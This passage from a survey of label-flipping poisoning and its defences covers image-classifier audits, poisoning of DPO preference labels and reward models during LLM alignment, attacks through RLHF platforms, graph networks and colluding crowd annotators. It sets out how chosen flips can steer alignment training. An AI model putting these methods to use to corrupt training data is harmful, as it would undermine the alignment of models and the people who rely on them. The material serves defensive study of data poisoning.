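A more basic concern is that the neighbour check and the prototype audit both depend on the encoder's features. DINOv2 was not trained on CIFAR-10's labels, but a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features and the correct labels gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 right. On medical scans, satellite images or photographs of factory parts, images of the same class might not lie close together in its feature space, and both audits would then have little signal for finding flipped labels. Using the larger version of DINOv2 raised the prototype audit's AUPRC on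 dogs from 0.73 to 0.87, so feature quality clearly matters.

An owner with such a good encoder might also have little reason to train a small network from scratch. When Jha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained model on FLIP's labels, attack success was held to 40.2% without any audit.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an audit needs a stopping rule that an owner could apply without knowing which labels are wrong. It should then retrain the model several times and compare its clean accuracy and attack success with those of a model trained on clean labels. It should report accuracy for the source class as well as overall, because FLIP does most of its damage in that class and an audit that deletes cat-like dogs could add to the damage.

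Three simple controls would make the results easier to interpret. Deleting the same number of images at random would show how much of any change comes from having less data. Running the audit on random flips with the same transition matrix as the attack would show whether chosen flips are harder to find than random ones, which Dey and Islam's experiments don't show. The test also needs a run with no attack, because most owners who audit their labels will not have been attacked and will still lose the deleted images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model and few reported running time.

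Evaluations should use more varied datasets. According to Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. When they ran a selection of the defences, only one kept both high accuracy and low attack success on ImageNet. Tests of audits that rely on a frozen encoder should include at least one dataset with images unlike the encoder's training data.

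The attacks should vary too, in method and size. Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor with 45 flips. An audit that deleted 2,981 images there would remove at least 65 good images for every flip it caught. With so few flips, missing a few might also matter more than it does with FLIP.

Finally, tests should assume that the attacker knows which audit the owner will run. About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had undergone some form of this test. When Dey and Islam let the attacker plan around the prototype audit, it caught 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack. The neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same flips, although in the ordinary test it had left attack success twice as high as the prototype audit had.

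## Do noise-robust methods protect preference labels?

DPO turns each preference label into a two-class problem: given a prompt and two responses, predict which one the annotator preferred. The language model makes this prediction through its own probabilities. Let y_w be the response labelled as the winner and y_l the other one, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to response y. A frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, gives it π_ref(y). The margin is

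h = β [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

where β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. A positive margin means that training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the margin into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)) that the annotator prefers y_w. The DPO loss is then ordinary cross-entropy:

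ℓ = −log p

Flipping a label changes the loss from ℓ to ℓ′ = −log(1 − p). The difference ℓ′ − ℓ is h, so a flip raises the loss most on pairs where the model is most confident in the right answer.

### Two corrections for random flips

Suppose that annotators flip each label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. There are two standard corrections:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′

robust loss = ((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

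Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the second. It is the backward correction used for classifiers. They proved that it equals the clean loss on average. A pair keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets the wrong one with probability ε, so the expected robust loss is

[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) + ε((1 − ε)ℓ′ − εℓ)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ

The ℓ′ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The conservative loss keeps an ℓ′ term. At ε = 0.1 it averages 0.82ℓ + 0.18ℓ′, which is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.82.

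The robust loss did very well on random flips. In one test, a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while plain DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The conservative loss did better when Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a separate reward model, which scores responses. It reached 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the plain loss and 0.94 for the robust one.

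Noise also raises the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as plain DPO does with clean labels, which is the same factor as in two-class classification.

### What one chosen flip does

An attacker decides which labels are wrong, so there is no average to take. Flipping one label changes the two losses by

robust: [((1 − ε)ℓ′ − εℓ) − ((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′)] / (1 − 2ε) = (ℓ′ − ℓ) / (1 − 2ε)

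conservative: [(1 − ε)ℓ′ + εℓ] − [(1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′] = (1 − 2ε)(ℓ′ − ℓ)

Plain DPO changes by ℓ′ − ℓ. At ε = 0.1 the robust loss therefore makes the flip count 1.25 times as much, and the conservative loss 0.8 times as much. At ε = 0.3 the factors are 2.5 and 0.4. Here is a pair for which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, with ε = 0.1:

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Change | Average with 10% random flips |
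|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Conservative | 0.33 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| Robust | −0.17 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 0.11 |

The robust loss gets the average right by exaggerating the difference between a correct label and a wrong one. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that its updates on a flipped pair go further in the wrong direction than those of the other two losses, and that the average is right only if flips are a minority.

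It would be a mistake to conclude that robust DPO is 1.25 times as easy to attack. The same factor applies to the correct labels, and multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't change which model minimises it. Take a group of pairs that the model can't tell apart and that all have the same right answer. These are the probabilities of the right answer that minimise each loss, again with ε = 0.1:

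| Share of the group flipped | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

All three losses switch to the wrong answer when the attacker flips more than half of the comparisons in a group. The conservative loss is less confident whether it is right or wrong. So the choice of loss hardly matters within one group, and an attacker who flips most of the comparisons on one topic succeeds against all three, as in the pug example. The losses differ more when flipping one pair affects the model's predictions on other pairs.

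### Adding up flips

To study that effect, Yang and colleagues (the May 2026 attack paper) use log-linear DPO. Each response has a fixed list of features ψ, of length at most 1, and the model gives it a probability proportional to e^(ψ·θ), where θ holds the trainable weights. The margin is then a linear function of θ. Since a flip changes the loss by h, it changes the gradient by a fixed vector,

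β(ψ(y_w) − ψ(y_l)), or βv for short

which stays the same throughout training. An attacker can therefore work out the effect of any set of flips on the gradient by adding up vectors, with no training runs.

The same step shows when the robust loss helps. Let A be the set of flipped pairs. Compared with training on clean labels, the flips shift the total gradient by

plain: β × (sum of v over A)

robust: β / (1 − 2ε) × (sum of v over A − ε × sum of v over all pairs)

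The robust shift is zero if the flipped pairs are representative, meaning that they contribute a share ε of the total. Suppose 90 comparisons are about cooking, each with v of length 1 in the same direction, and ten are about medicine, each with v of length 1 at right angles to the cooking direction. If the flips hit nine cooking pairs and one medical pair, the plain shift has length 9.1 (with β = 1) and the robust shift is zero. If the attacker flips all ten medical pairs instead, the plain shift is 10 and the robust shift is 15.9. The correction compensates for nine cooking flips that never happened and for only one of the ten medical flips, then multiplies the remaining error by 1.25.

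Yang and colleagues also derive a minimum number of flips. Suppose that the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel the clean gradient g† at that point. Each flip contributes a vector of length at most 2β, so

number of flips ≥ (‖g†‖ − δ) / (2β)

where δ is the length of leftover gradient that the attacker can tolerate. If ‖g†‖ is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. Lowering β weakens each flip, but it also shrinks the part of g† that comes from the data, so it isn't an automatic defence.

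The bound assumes that all the flips push in the same direction. If they don't, they add up more slowly, and a second condition takes account of this. Let B be the length of the longest flip vector and μ the largest cosine similarity between any two. No set of K flips can succeed if

(‖g†‖ − δ)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1, a hundred flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 100 if the flips are all parallel, 46 if μ is 0.2, and 10 if they are all at right angles to each other. If the gradient is longer than the limit, the owner has a proof of safety against that particular target. If it isn't, an attack may still be impossible, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

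The researchers built two attacks on this. One searches for the smallest set of flips that succeeds and suits only small datasets, while the other adds flips one at a time. On 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, both attacks found the seven flips that the researchers had used to define the target. The resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. But a target defined by flipping labels can always be reached by flipping labels, so the test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a target of their own. The attacker in the test also knew the features.

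Tests in which the attacker tried to reverse what the model had learned give a better indication. They used 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The greedy attack left 67% to 70% of the target gradient uncancelled when it flipped 5% of the labels, and 10% to 17% when it flipped 30%. An attacker who can flip only a few per cent of the labels falls well short of such an ambitious goal, but may be able to achieve more modest ones.

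### Fewer flips for the same result

Counting flips can understate an attack, because different sets of flips can train the same model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest such set for a reward model that scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features.

Suppose politeness is the only feature, and the preferred response is more polite by 1, 1, 1 and 3 points in four comparisons. Flipping the first three labels removes three points of evidence for politeness, and so does flipping only the fourth. The labels affect the trained weights only through the total evidence for each feature, so an attacker who planned the three flips can get the same weights with one.

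With n features and N comparisons, the attacker has to match n totals and can choose among N labels. N is usually much larger than n, so many sets of labels give the same totals. Kusaka and colleagues write the search as a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, and they can apply it to the output of any existing flipping attack. They report needing far fewer flips, particularly when there are few features relative to comparisons.

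They also give a lower bound. Write the planned change to each label as a list of N numbers, and keep only the component z that affects the feature totals. When cost means the number of flips, it can't fall below

(sum of the squares of the entries of z) / (largest absolute entry of z)

In the politeness example, z is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75) and the bound is 0.75 / 0.75 = 1. The single flip achieves this bound. In the theory, the attacker can flip a fraction of a label, which is realistic only when several annotators judge each comparison. With one label per comparison, the attacker has to round to whole flips, and the match is no longer exact.

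This redundancy is also a concern for anyone who audits labels, because an attacker who can choose among many equivalent sets of flips could use more flips than necessary and pick the ones that look most natural.

### Removing the comparisons that matter most

Yang and colleagues published a defence in October 2026 that makes no attempt to find the flipped labels. It scores each comparison by how much a flip could matter:

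s_i = β ‖ψ(y_w) − ψ(y_l)‖

Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison leaves its score unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence the score. In Trim-K, the owner assumes that at most K of the N labels are wrong and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the highest-scoring ones very little weight.

For any set of up to K flips, the average gradient after trimming differs from that of plain DPO on clean labels by at most

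b + K s_(K+1) / (N − K)

where s_(K+1) is the highest score that remains and b is the bias from deleting comparisons whose labels may have been correct. The bias is at most (K s_(K+1) + the sum of the K highest scores) / N. Dividing the whole bound by a measure of the loss's curvature turns it into a limit on how far the trained weights can move. The result covers an attacker who knows the defence, provided that K is large enough and the weights stay within a bounded region.

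The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than no defence. Without a defence, K flips shift plain DPO's average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. That sum is one of the terms in the limit on b, so the bound an owner can calculate is always larger with trimming than with no defence. The true bias can be far smaller than its limit, in which case trimming does help, but calculating the true bias requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

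Experiments are therefore a better guide. The experiments below used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with features from a frozen text encoder, and flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the highest-scoring pairs, or with the greedy targeted attack. The figures are KL divergences from the policy that plain DPO learns from clean labels, so lower is better and zero means the policies are identical.

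| Training method | No flips | Random | Highest-scoring | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
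| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

(Robust DPO and the trimming methods received the true flip rate, including zero in the first column. The penalty pulls the weights towards the reference model.)

Robust DPO was the best method under random flips, with a quarter of plain DPO's divergence, but the worst under the targeted attack, with nearly four times plain DPO's. The owner had given it the correct flip rate in both cases, so the only difference was which labels were wrong. DR-DPO did almost as badly under the targeted attack. It is in effect a soft loss-based filter because it gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, and such filters can give less weight to correct labels once the model has fitted the wrong ones. The comparison didn't include conservative DPO.

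Trim-K worked well against flips on the highest-scoring pairs because it deleted all of them. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence. It deleted only 42% of those flips, so the share of wrong labels fell from 30% to about 25%, and it also discarded nearly 28,000 correct labels.

The methods that held up best against the targeted attack were those that keep the model near its starting point. WDPO, a method built for shifts in the data, had almost the same divergence from the clean policy whatever the attacker did, but its divergence was nearly as large when there was no attack. The distances between trained weights suggest that the penalty, too, helped mainly by keeping the model near its start. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean policy and 40.3 away from it, with the reference model halfway between them, about 20.2 from the clean policy. After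 the attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean policy, and plain DPO 30.7. By this measure, which is cruder than divergence, the owner would have done slightly better not to train than to use Trim-K with the penalty.

The defence is harder to justify against smaller attacks. In the tests with 6,000 comparisons, targeted flips of 5% of the labels moved plain DPO by 0.015 on the Reddit data and Trim-K with the penalty by 0.030. These tests used two candidate responses per prompt, and their results are on a different scale from the table. At 30%, plain DPO moved by 0.110 and Trim-K with the penalty by 0.039. The penalty alone gave 0.043, so trimming added little. An owner also has to choose K. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and picked the K that brought Trim-K without the penalty closest to the clean policy, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs.

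### Full language models

The factors of 1.25 and 0.8 come from the loss alone, so they hold for any model. But in a neural network, the gradient shift caused by a flip depends on the weights as well as the two responses, so the attacker's sums and the defender's scores become inaccurate as the weights change. Freezing everything except a language model's last layer doesn't make the shift fully constant, because the model computes a separate set of probabilities for each token, and these don't cancel between two different responses as they do in the log-linear formula. The results apply most directly to reward models that use fixed features, as in the analysis by Kusaka and colleagues.

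Yang and colleagues also went beyond the log-linear case by training a network with eight hidden units on frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped by a targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K and the penalty together. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence of the combined method to 0.106. The ranking is the same as before, but this network is much simpler than a model that generates text.

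Tests of the noise-robust losses on larger models have mostly used random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on comparisons of chatbot answers. Its win rate improved by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

Other methods let the flip rate vary between comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a single rate for all comparisons is unrealistic. They cite an earlier finding that ten percentage points more flips can cut a model's win rate by 30%. Their loss, −log((1 − ε_i)p + ε_i(1 − p)), is the forward correction from classification with a separate flip rate ε_i for each pair. A small model estimates ε_i from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the language model's margin.

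The weight that each loss gives a comparison in its gradient shows how differently this one treats a suspicious label. With a flip rate of 0.1:

| Probability the model gives the label | Plain | Conservative | Robust | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

The new loss nearly ignores labels that contradict the model's confident predictions, and it trains on the opposite label if the estimated flip rate rises above one half. That should limit the damage from isolated flips, whether or not an attacker chose them. But like the filters for image classifiers, the loss relies on the model having learned the right answer first, which may not happen if an attacker flips most of the comparisons on one topic. The features used to predict the flip rate don't include the topic.

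*RE-PO*, presented in 2026, also estimates the probability that each label is correct, and its description lists adversarial feedback among the causes of wrong labels. The estimate could fail in the same way if it depends on what the model learned from the flipped labels.

Topic-based flipping is easy to carry out. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the software that a company uses to train its model. The company wants less hate speech, but the software uses a text classifier to find comparisons involving hate speech and swaps their winners and losers. Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models on the corrupted data. Flipping all of these comparisons lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% for one model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for the other. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by about two points and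 one point, respectively. Entezami and Naseh report that language models trained with the corrupted reward models moved towards the behaviour the company was trying to remove.

Even with no attack, the clean reward models disagreed with about a third of the labels, because people's preferences are much harder to predict than whether a photograph shows a truck. This makes label audits harder too. Suppose an attacker flips 30 of 1,000 comparisons and an audit flags every label that such a model disagrees with. It would flag about 330 of the 970 honest labels and, if the flipped comparisons are no easier to judge than the rest, about 20 of the 30 flipped ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct. Better reward models would improve on this, but where annotators disagree, it would still be hard to tell a flipped label from an unusual opinion.

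## What do purpose-built defences, repeated annotation and hand checks add?

Most of the methods so far take a dataset with one label per example and try to cope with its errors. The dataset's owner can also change suspicious labels, simulate attacks during training, pay several people to label each example, or ask someone trustworthy to check a sample of the labels.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

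Paudice and colleagues published a defence alongside their greedy attack. For each training example, the defence finds the k most similar other examples. If the share of their most common label reaches a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, the example takes that label. The owner can repeat this step until no label changes. A damaging attack tends to flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours should have the correct label.

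In the main tests, the threshold η was 0.5. With two classes, one label always has at least half of the votes, so at this setting the method ignores an example's own label and uses the majority label among its neighbours. Higher thresholds gave less protection because they changed fewer labels. A larger k worked better when many labels were flipped, and a smaller k when few or none were.

With 20 of the 100 training labels flipped, relabelling brought the error back to about its level without the attack for breast cancer records and spam, and slightly above it for handwritten digits. With no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. But Paudice and colleagues chose k using another 100 examples whose labels the attacker could not change. An owner with those 100 trusted examples could train on them instead.

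Relabelling points to match their neighbours also fails when most of the neighbours carry the same wrong label. In the example of the 60 pugs, assume that each pug's 20 nearest neighbours are all pugs. If an attacker labels 20 of the 60 "cat" at random, about a third of each pug's neighbours are labelled "cat", and relabelling corrects nearly all the flips. If the attacker labels 40 of them "cat", the share rises to about two-thirds, and relabelling changes most of the remaining 20 labels to "cat" as well. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips to future work.

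Dey and Islam's neighbour check takes a similar vote on frozen features, but deletes examples instead of relabelling them.

### Training against a simulated attacker

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* proposes FLORAL, which flips labels on purpose during training. It uses a support vector machine, which gives each training example a weight λ_i between zero and a fixed maximum, and classifies a new example x by the sign of

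Σ_i λ_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b

Here y_i is the label (+1 or −1), k measures how similar two examples are, and b is a constant. Examples with zero weight don't affect the boundary, but flipping the label of an example with a large weight can move the boundary a long way.

In each round, a simulated attacker picks the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half of them. The model takes one training step on the altered labels. The next round starts from the original labels, and the attacker picks again using the new weights. The film-review experiments ran for 1,000 rounds.

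FLORAL flips labels that have large weights, which discourages the model from relying heavily on any one label. When there are only two classes, it can also undo the attacker's flips, since flipping a label twice restores it. On artificial data, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips. But it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so it also flips correct labels.

The study compares FLORAL with an ordinary support vector machine, neighbour relabelling, and the corrected kernel of Biggio and colleagues, a noise-robust method that assumes every label flips independently with the same probability. The corrected kernel and the relabelling method received settings matched to the true flip rate. These are accuracies at the end of training:

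| Dataset and share of labels flipped | No defence | Corrected kernel | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Artificial data, 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, 5% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, 25% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 52.6% | 78.8% |
| Film reviews, 10% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
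| Film reviews, 40% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

(The flips in the digit rows come from an attack by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues.)

The corrected kernel did slightly worse than no defence in every row. FLORAL gained five to eight points at a flip rate of 25%, but a point or less at 5% and 10%, so an owner worried about a 3% flip rate has little to gain from it.

On the film reviews, comparing FLORAL only with RoBERTa, the language model that supplied the features, overstates FLORAL's advantage. With 40% of labels flipped, RoBERTa reached 77.2%, nine points below FLORAL, but an ordinary support vector machine trained on the same features did almost as well as FLORAL. If RoBERTa learned those features from correct labels, a dataset owner with only the flipped labels couldn't reproduce even the support vector machine's result.

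Neighbour relabelling substantially reduced accuracy in three of the rows. The 52.6% on digits is about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, so relabelling had probably spread one label across most of the dataset. The same method did well against flips chosen by Paudice and colleagues' own attack. With 25% of the labels in the artificial data flipped, it reached 90.6%, compared with 90.3% for FLORAL and 82.2% for no defence. An owner who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether relabelling will help or harm.

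The study also proves that FLORAL's training converges to an equilibrium between the model and the simulated attacker if it starts close enough to one. The proof doesn't bound the harm a given number of flips can do, and the tests didn't include attacks designed to get around FLORAL.

### Rehearsed attacks on graphs

Some datasets include links between items, such as citations between papers. A graph neural network classifies each item partly from the items linked to it, and often has few labels to learn from. Cora ML, a collection of 2,810 papers in seven subjects, has only 140 training labels, so one wrong label can affect many predictions.

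Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, extended FLORAL's approach to graphs. Their method, CoLAT, chooses which labels to flip with the help of a second network, the detector, which turns each item into a list of numbers z of length one. For each pair of linked items i and j, the detector's loss is

1 − z_i · z_j if their labels match

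max(0, z_i · z_j − γ) if their labels differ

where γ is a margin between 0.3 and 0.7. Training therefore pulls linked items with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. An item's score is its average loss over its links. Suppose that a paper has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the four papers linked to it, which all carry the same label, and that γ is 0.5. The paper scores 0.1 if it carries that label too and 0.4 if it doesn't.

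CoLAT takes the items with the highest scores and changes each one's label to the different label that most increases the classifier's loss. It then trains the classifier on the result, updates the detector and repeats. Each round flips a preset share of the labels, between 3% and 10%.

Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against three published attacks, two that flip labels between two classes and one that uses all the classes. Three of the comparison methods were built for accidental noise. PIGNN relies on estimates of whether pairs of items share a class, RTGNN trusts items with a low loss and corrects others, and CRGNN trains on altered copies of the graph. These are accuracies on Cora ML under one of the two-class attacks and the multi-class attack:

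| Training method | No flips | Two-class attack, 10% | Two-class attack, 30% | Multi-class attack, 10% | Multi-class attack, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 64.7% | 46.3% | 66.7% | 35.6% |
| PIGNN | 82.4% | 67.3% | 45.8% | 74.5% | 48.9% |
| RTGNN | 63.0% | 58.9% | 38.2% | 57.4% | 43.6% |
| CRGNN | 80.9% | 63.1% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 34.2% |
| CoLAT | 83.8% | 77.7% | 53.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

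PIGNN helped considerably against the multi-class attack but hardly at all against this two-class attack. On Citeseer, another citation dataset, it beat CoLAT when the multi-class attack flipped 20% of the labels (69.8% versus 62.0%). CoLAT did best in most of the other tests.

It is less clear why CoLAT works. In one run on Cora ML, the attacker had flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored ten of them, moved seven to another wrong class and mislabelled 13 items that had been correct, which left 31 wrong labels. Accuracy still rose by 12 points. The gain can't have come from fewer wrong labels, so it presumably came from training on labels that keep changing. In another test, correcting labels once with the detector before ordinary training gained about 8 points, compared with about 26 for the full method.

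CoLAT trains quickly, taking 7.7 seconds on a graph of about 34,000 physicists, compared with 4.2 for ordinary training and 859 for RTGNN. But it assumes that linked items usually belong to the same class. On a graph of product ratings where they often don't, it lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 38.9% even without an attack. An attacker who flips the labels of a whole group of linked items the same way would also leave few mismatched links for the detector to score. Bissessur and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and they describe designing a strong attack of this kind as an open problem.

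### Several annotators per item

Suppose that three people label each item and the majority label wins. With two classes, if each person is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of items

The same calculation applies to collusion. If 10% of a large pool of annotators collude and the owner assigns three people to each item at random, the colluders hold a majority on 2.8% of items. With five annotators per item, the figure falls to 0.9%.

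For CIFAR-10, 2.8% is 1,400 images, nearly the budget of 1,500 in the running example. But the colluders get those images at random, and only about 140 will be dogs, so an attacker who needs 1,416 particular dogs labelled "cat" has almost no chance.

If annotators can pick their items, random assignment no longer limits the attacker. Three labels for each of 50,000 images make 150,000 labels, and an attacker who controls a tenth of the annotators supplies 15,000 of them. Two votes decide an image's label, so the attacker can control 7,500 images of their choice, or 15% of the dataset. The 1,500 flips need only 3,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

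Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that workers on real platforms can often choose which items to label. Their attack targets items on which honest annotators disagree, where one extra vote can change the result and a dissenting vote doesn't look odd. The attacker doesn't need to know how the owner combines the votes and can plan against a substitute method.

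Such an attacker has more influence over preference labels, because honest annotators disagree on them more often. If honest annotators choose the more popular response 75% of the time, two of them will disagree on 37.5% of comparisons, and a single colluder acting as the third annotator decides all of those. If the task is instead to give photographs one of two labels, and honest annotators are correct 95% of the time, the colluder decides only 9.5%.

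### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority vote treats everyone alike. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, gives each annotator their own transition matrix, usually called a confusion matrix, and estimates it without knowing the true labels. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the usual procedure. It starts from a first guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's matrix from how often they agree with it. It then uses the matrices to work out new labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The label for an item is the class c that maximises

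log π_c + Σ_m log P(annotator m gives their label | true class c)

where π_c is the share of items in class c. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and an annotator who is right with probability a on both, that annotator's vote has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). One annotator with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.2, slightly more than five annotators with 60% accuracy put together.

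Crude sabotage doesn't work well against this because an annotator who is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, so their votes count towards the right answer. In simulations, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) found that two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the workers were saboteurs, although the results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs rose.

The model assumes that annotators err independently given the true class, and that each annotator is equally reliable on every item of a class, which makes each annotator's noise class-dependent. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example, with no attacker, in which the second assumption fails. Some workers are experts on only one type of item, and the model gives them so much weight that it mislabels the other type, while majority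 vote remains accurate.

Colluders can exploit the same weakness. In the attack by Miao and colleagues, they agree with honest annotators on items they can't overturn. This earns them a high reliability score, which they use to overturn other items. The attack assumes they can see the honest annotators' labels.

Weighting annotators by estimated reliability can make a careful attack much easier than a simple majority vote would. Suppose honest annotators are right 90% of the time, and colluders answer correctly except on the 3% of items they want to flip. Even if the model counts every flip as an error, a colluder has an estimated accuracy of 97% and a weight of 3.5, so two colluders outweigh three honest annotators, 7.0 to 6.6. If five annotators are assigned to each item at random from a pool in which 10% collude, at least two are colluders on 8.1% of items. Flipping a majority vote would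 take at least three colluders, which occurs on only 0.9% of items.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. Colluding annotators all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene labels quickly fell to about 50%, which means that nearly every targeted item received the colluders' wrong answer. The accuracy of majority vote fell more slowly.

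The study's own defence measures how often each pair of annotators agrees. If honest annotators make independent errors, their agreement rates follow a simple mathematical structure that colluders tend to break. The method uses this to split annotators into two groups, but agreement rates alone are not enough to identify the honest group. The owner can assume the larger group is honest or include one annotator known to be honest. With one trusted annotator, the method often worked even when most annotators were colluding.

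It works best against greedy colluders. When the colluders imitated honest annotators on most items and corrupted only a few, the method put everyone in one group and missed the attack. A rough calculation shows why. Two honest annotators with 90% accuracy on two classes agree on 82% of items. Two colluders who behave the same way, except for a shared wrong answer on 3% of items, agree on 82.5%. Over 1,000 shared items, chance moves an agreement rate by more than this half-point difference. The theory also requires more honest annotators than the square of the number of classes, so a ten-class dataset needs more than 100 of them.

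Collusion does even more damage where workers give numbers instead of choosing a class, since extreme values can shift a weighted average by a large amount. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacked a set of 700 documents that workers rated for sentiment from −100 to 100. With 10% of the workers malicious, the average error rose to 93.69 under one reliability-weighting method. The study proposes two defences that reduce the error, one that takes a median of weighted averages and one that removes workers with suspiciously high influence.

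At the base rate Wei and colleagues paid, one label for every CIFAR-10 image costs $150, three cost $450 and five cost $750. Everyday photographs are cheap to label at that rate, but when the annotators are radiologists, even a second label for every image may be too expensive.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Hand checks don't depend on features, links or the behaviour of a model. If a share p of the labels is flipped and a reliable person checks n labels at random, the chance of meeting at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For CIFAR-10:

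| Flipped labels | Share of dataset | Chance of meeting one in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3% | 95% | about 100 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 45% | about 500 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |

These figures hold however the attacker chose the flips, because the owner draws the sample at random. The clustered pugs are as likely to be drawn as scattered mistakes. But 100 checks would have a more than 90% chance of missing the backdoor that Xu and colleagues planted with 45 flips.

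Finding a flipped label also doesn't prove there was an attack, because ordinary datasets contain wrong labels too. With an accidental error rate of 3%, 100 checks find three wrong labels on average. If an attacker flips another 3%, the average rises to about six, but 100 checks would also find six or more in around 8% of datasets with no attack. An attack on 0.6% of labels raises the average only from 3 to 3.6. Distinguishing that attack from accidental error with any confidence takes over 3,000 checks, even if the owner knows the accidental rate exactly, which is unlikely.

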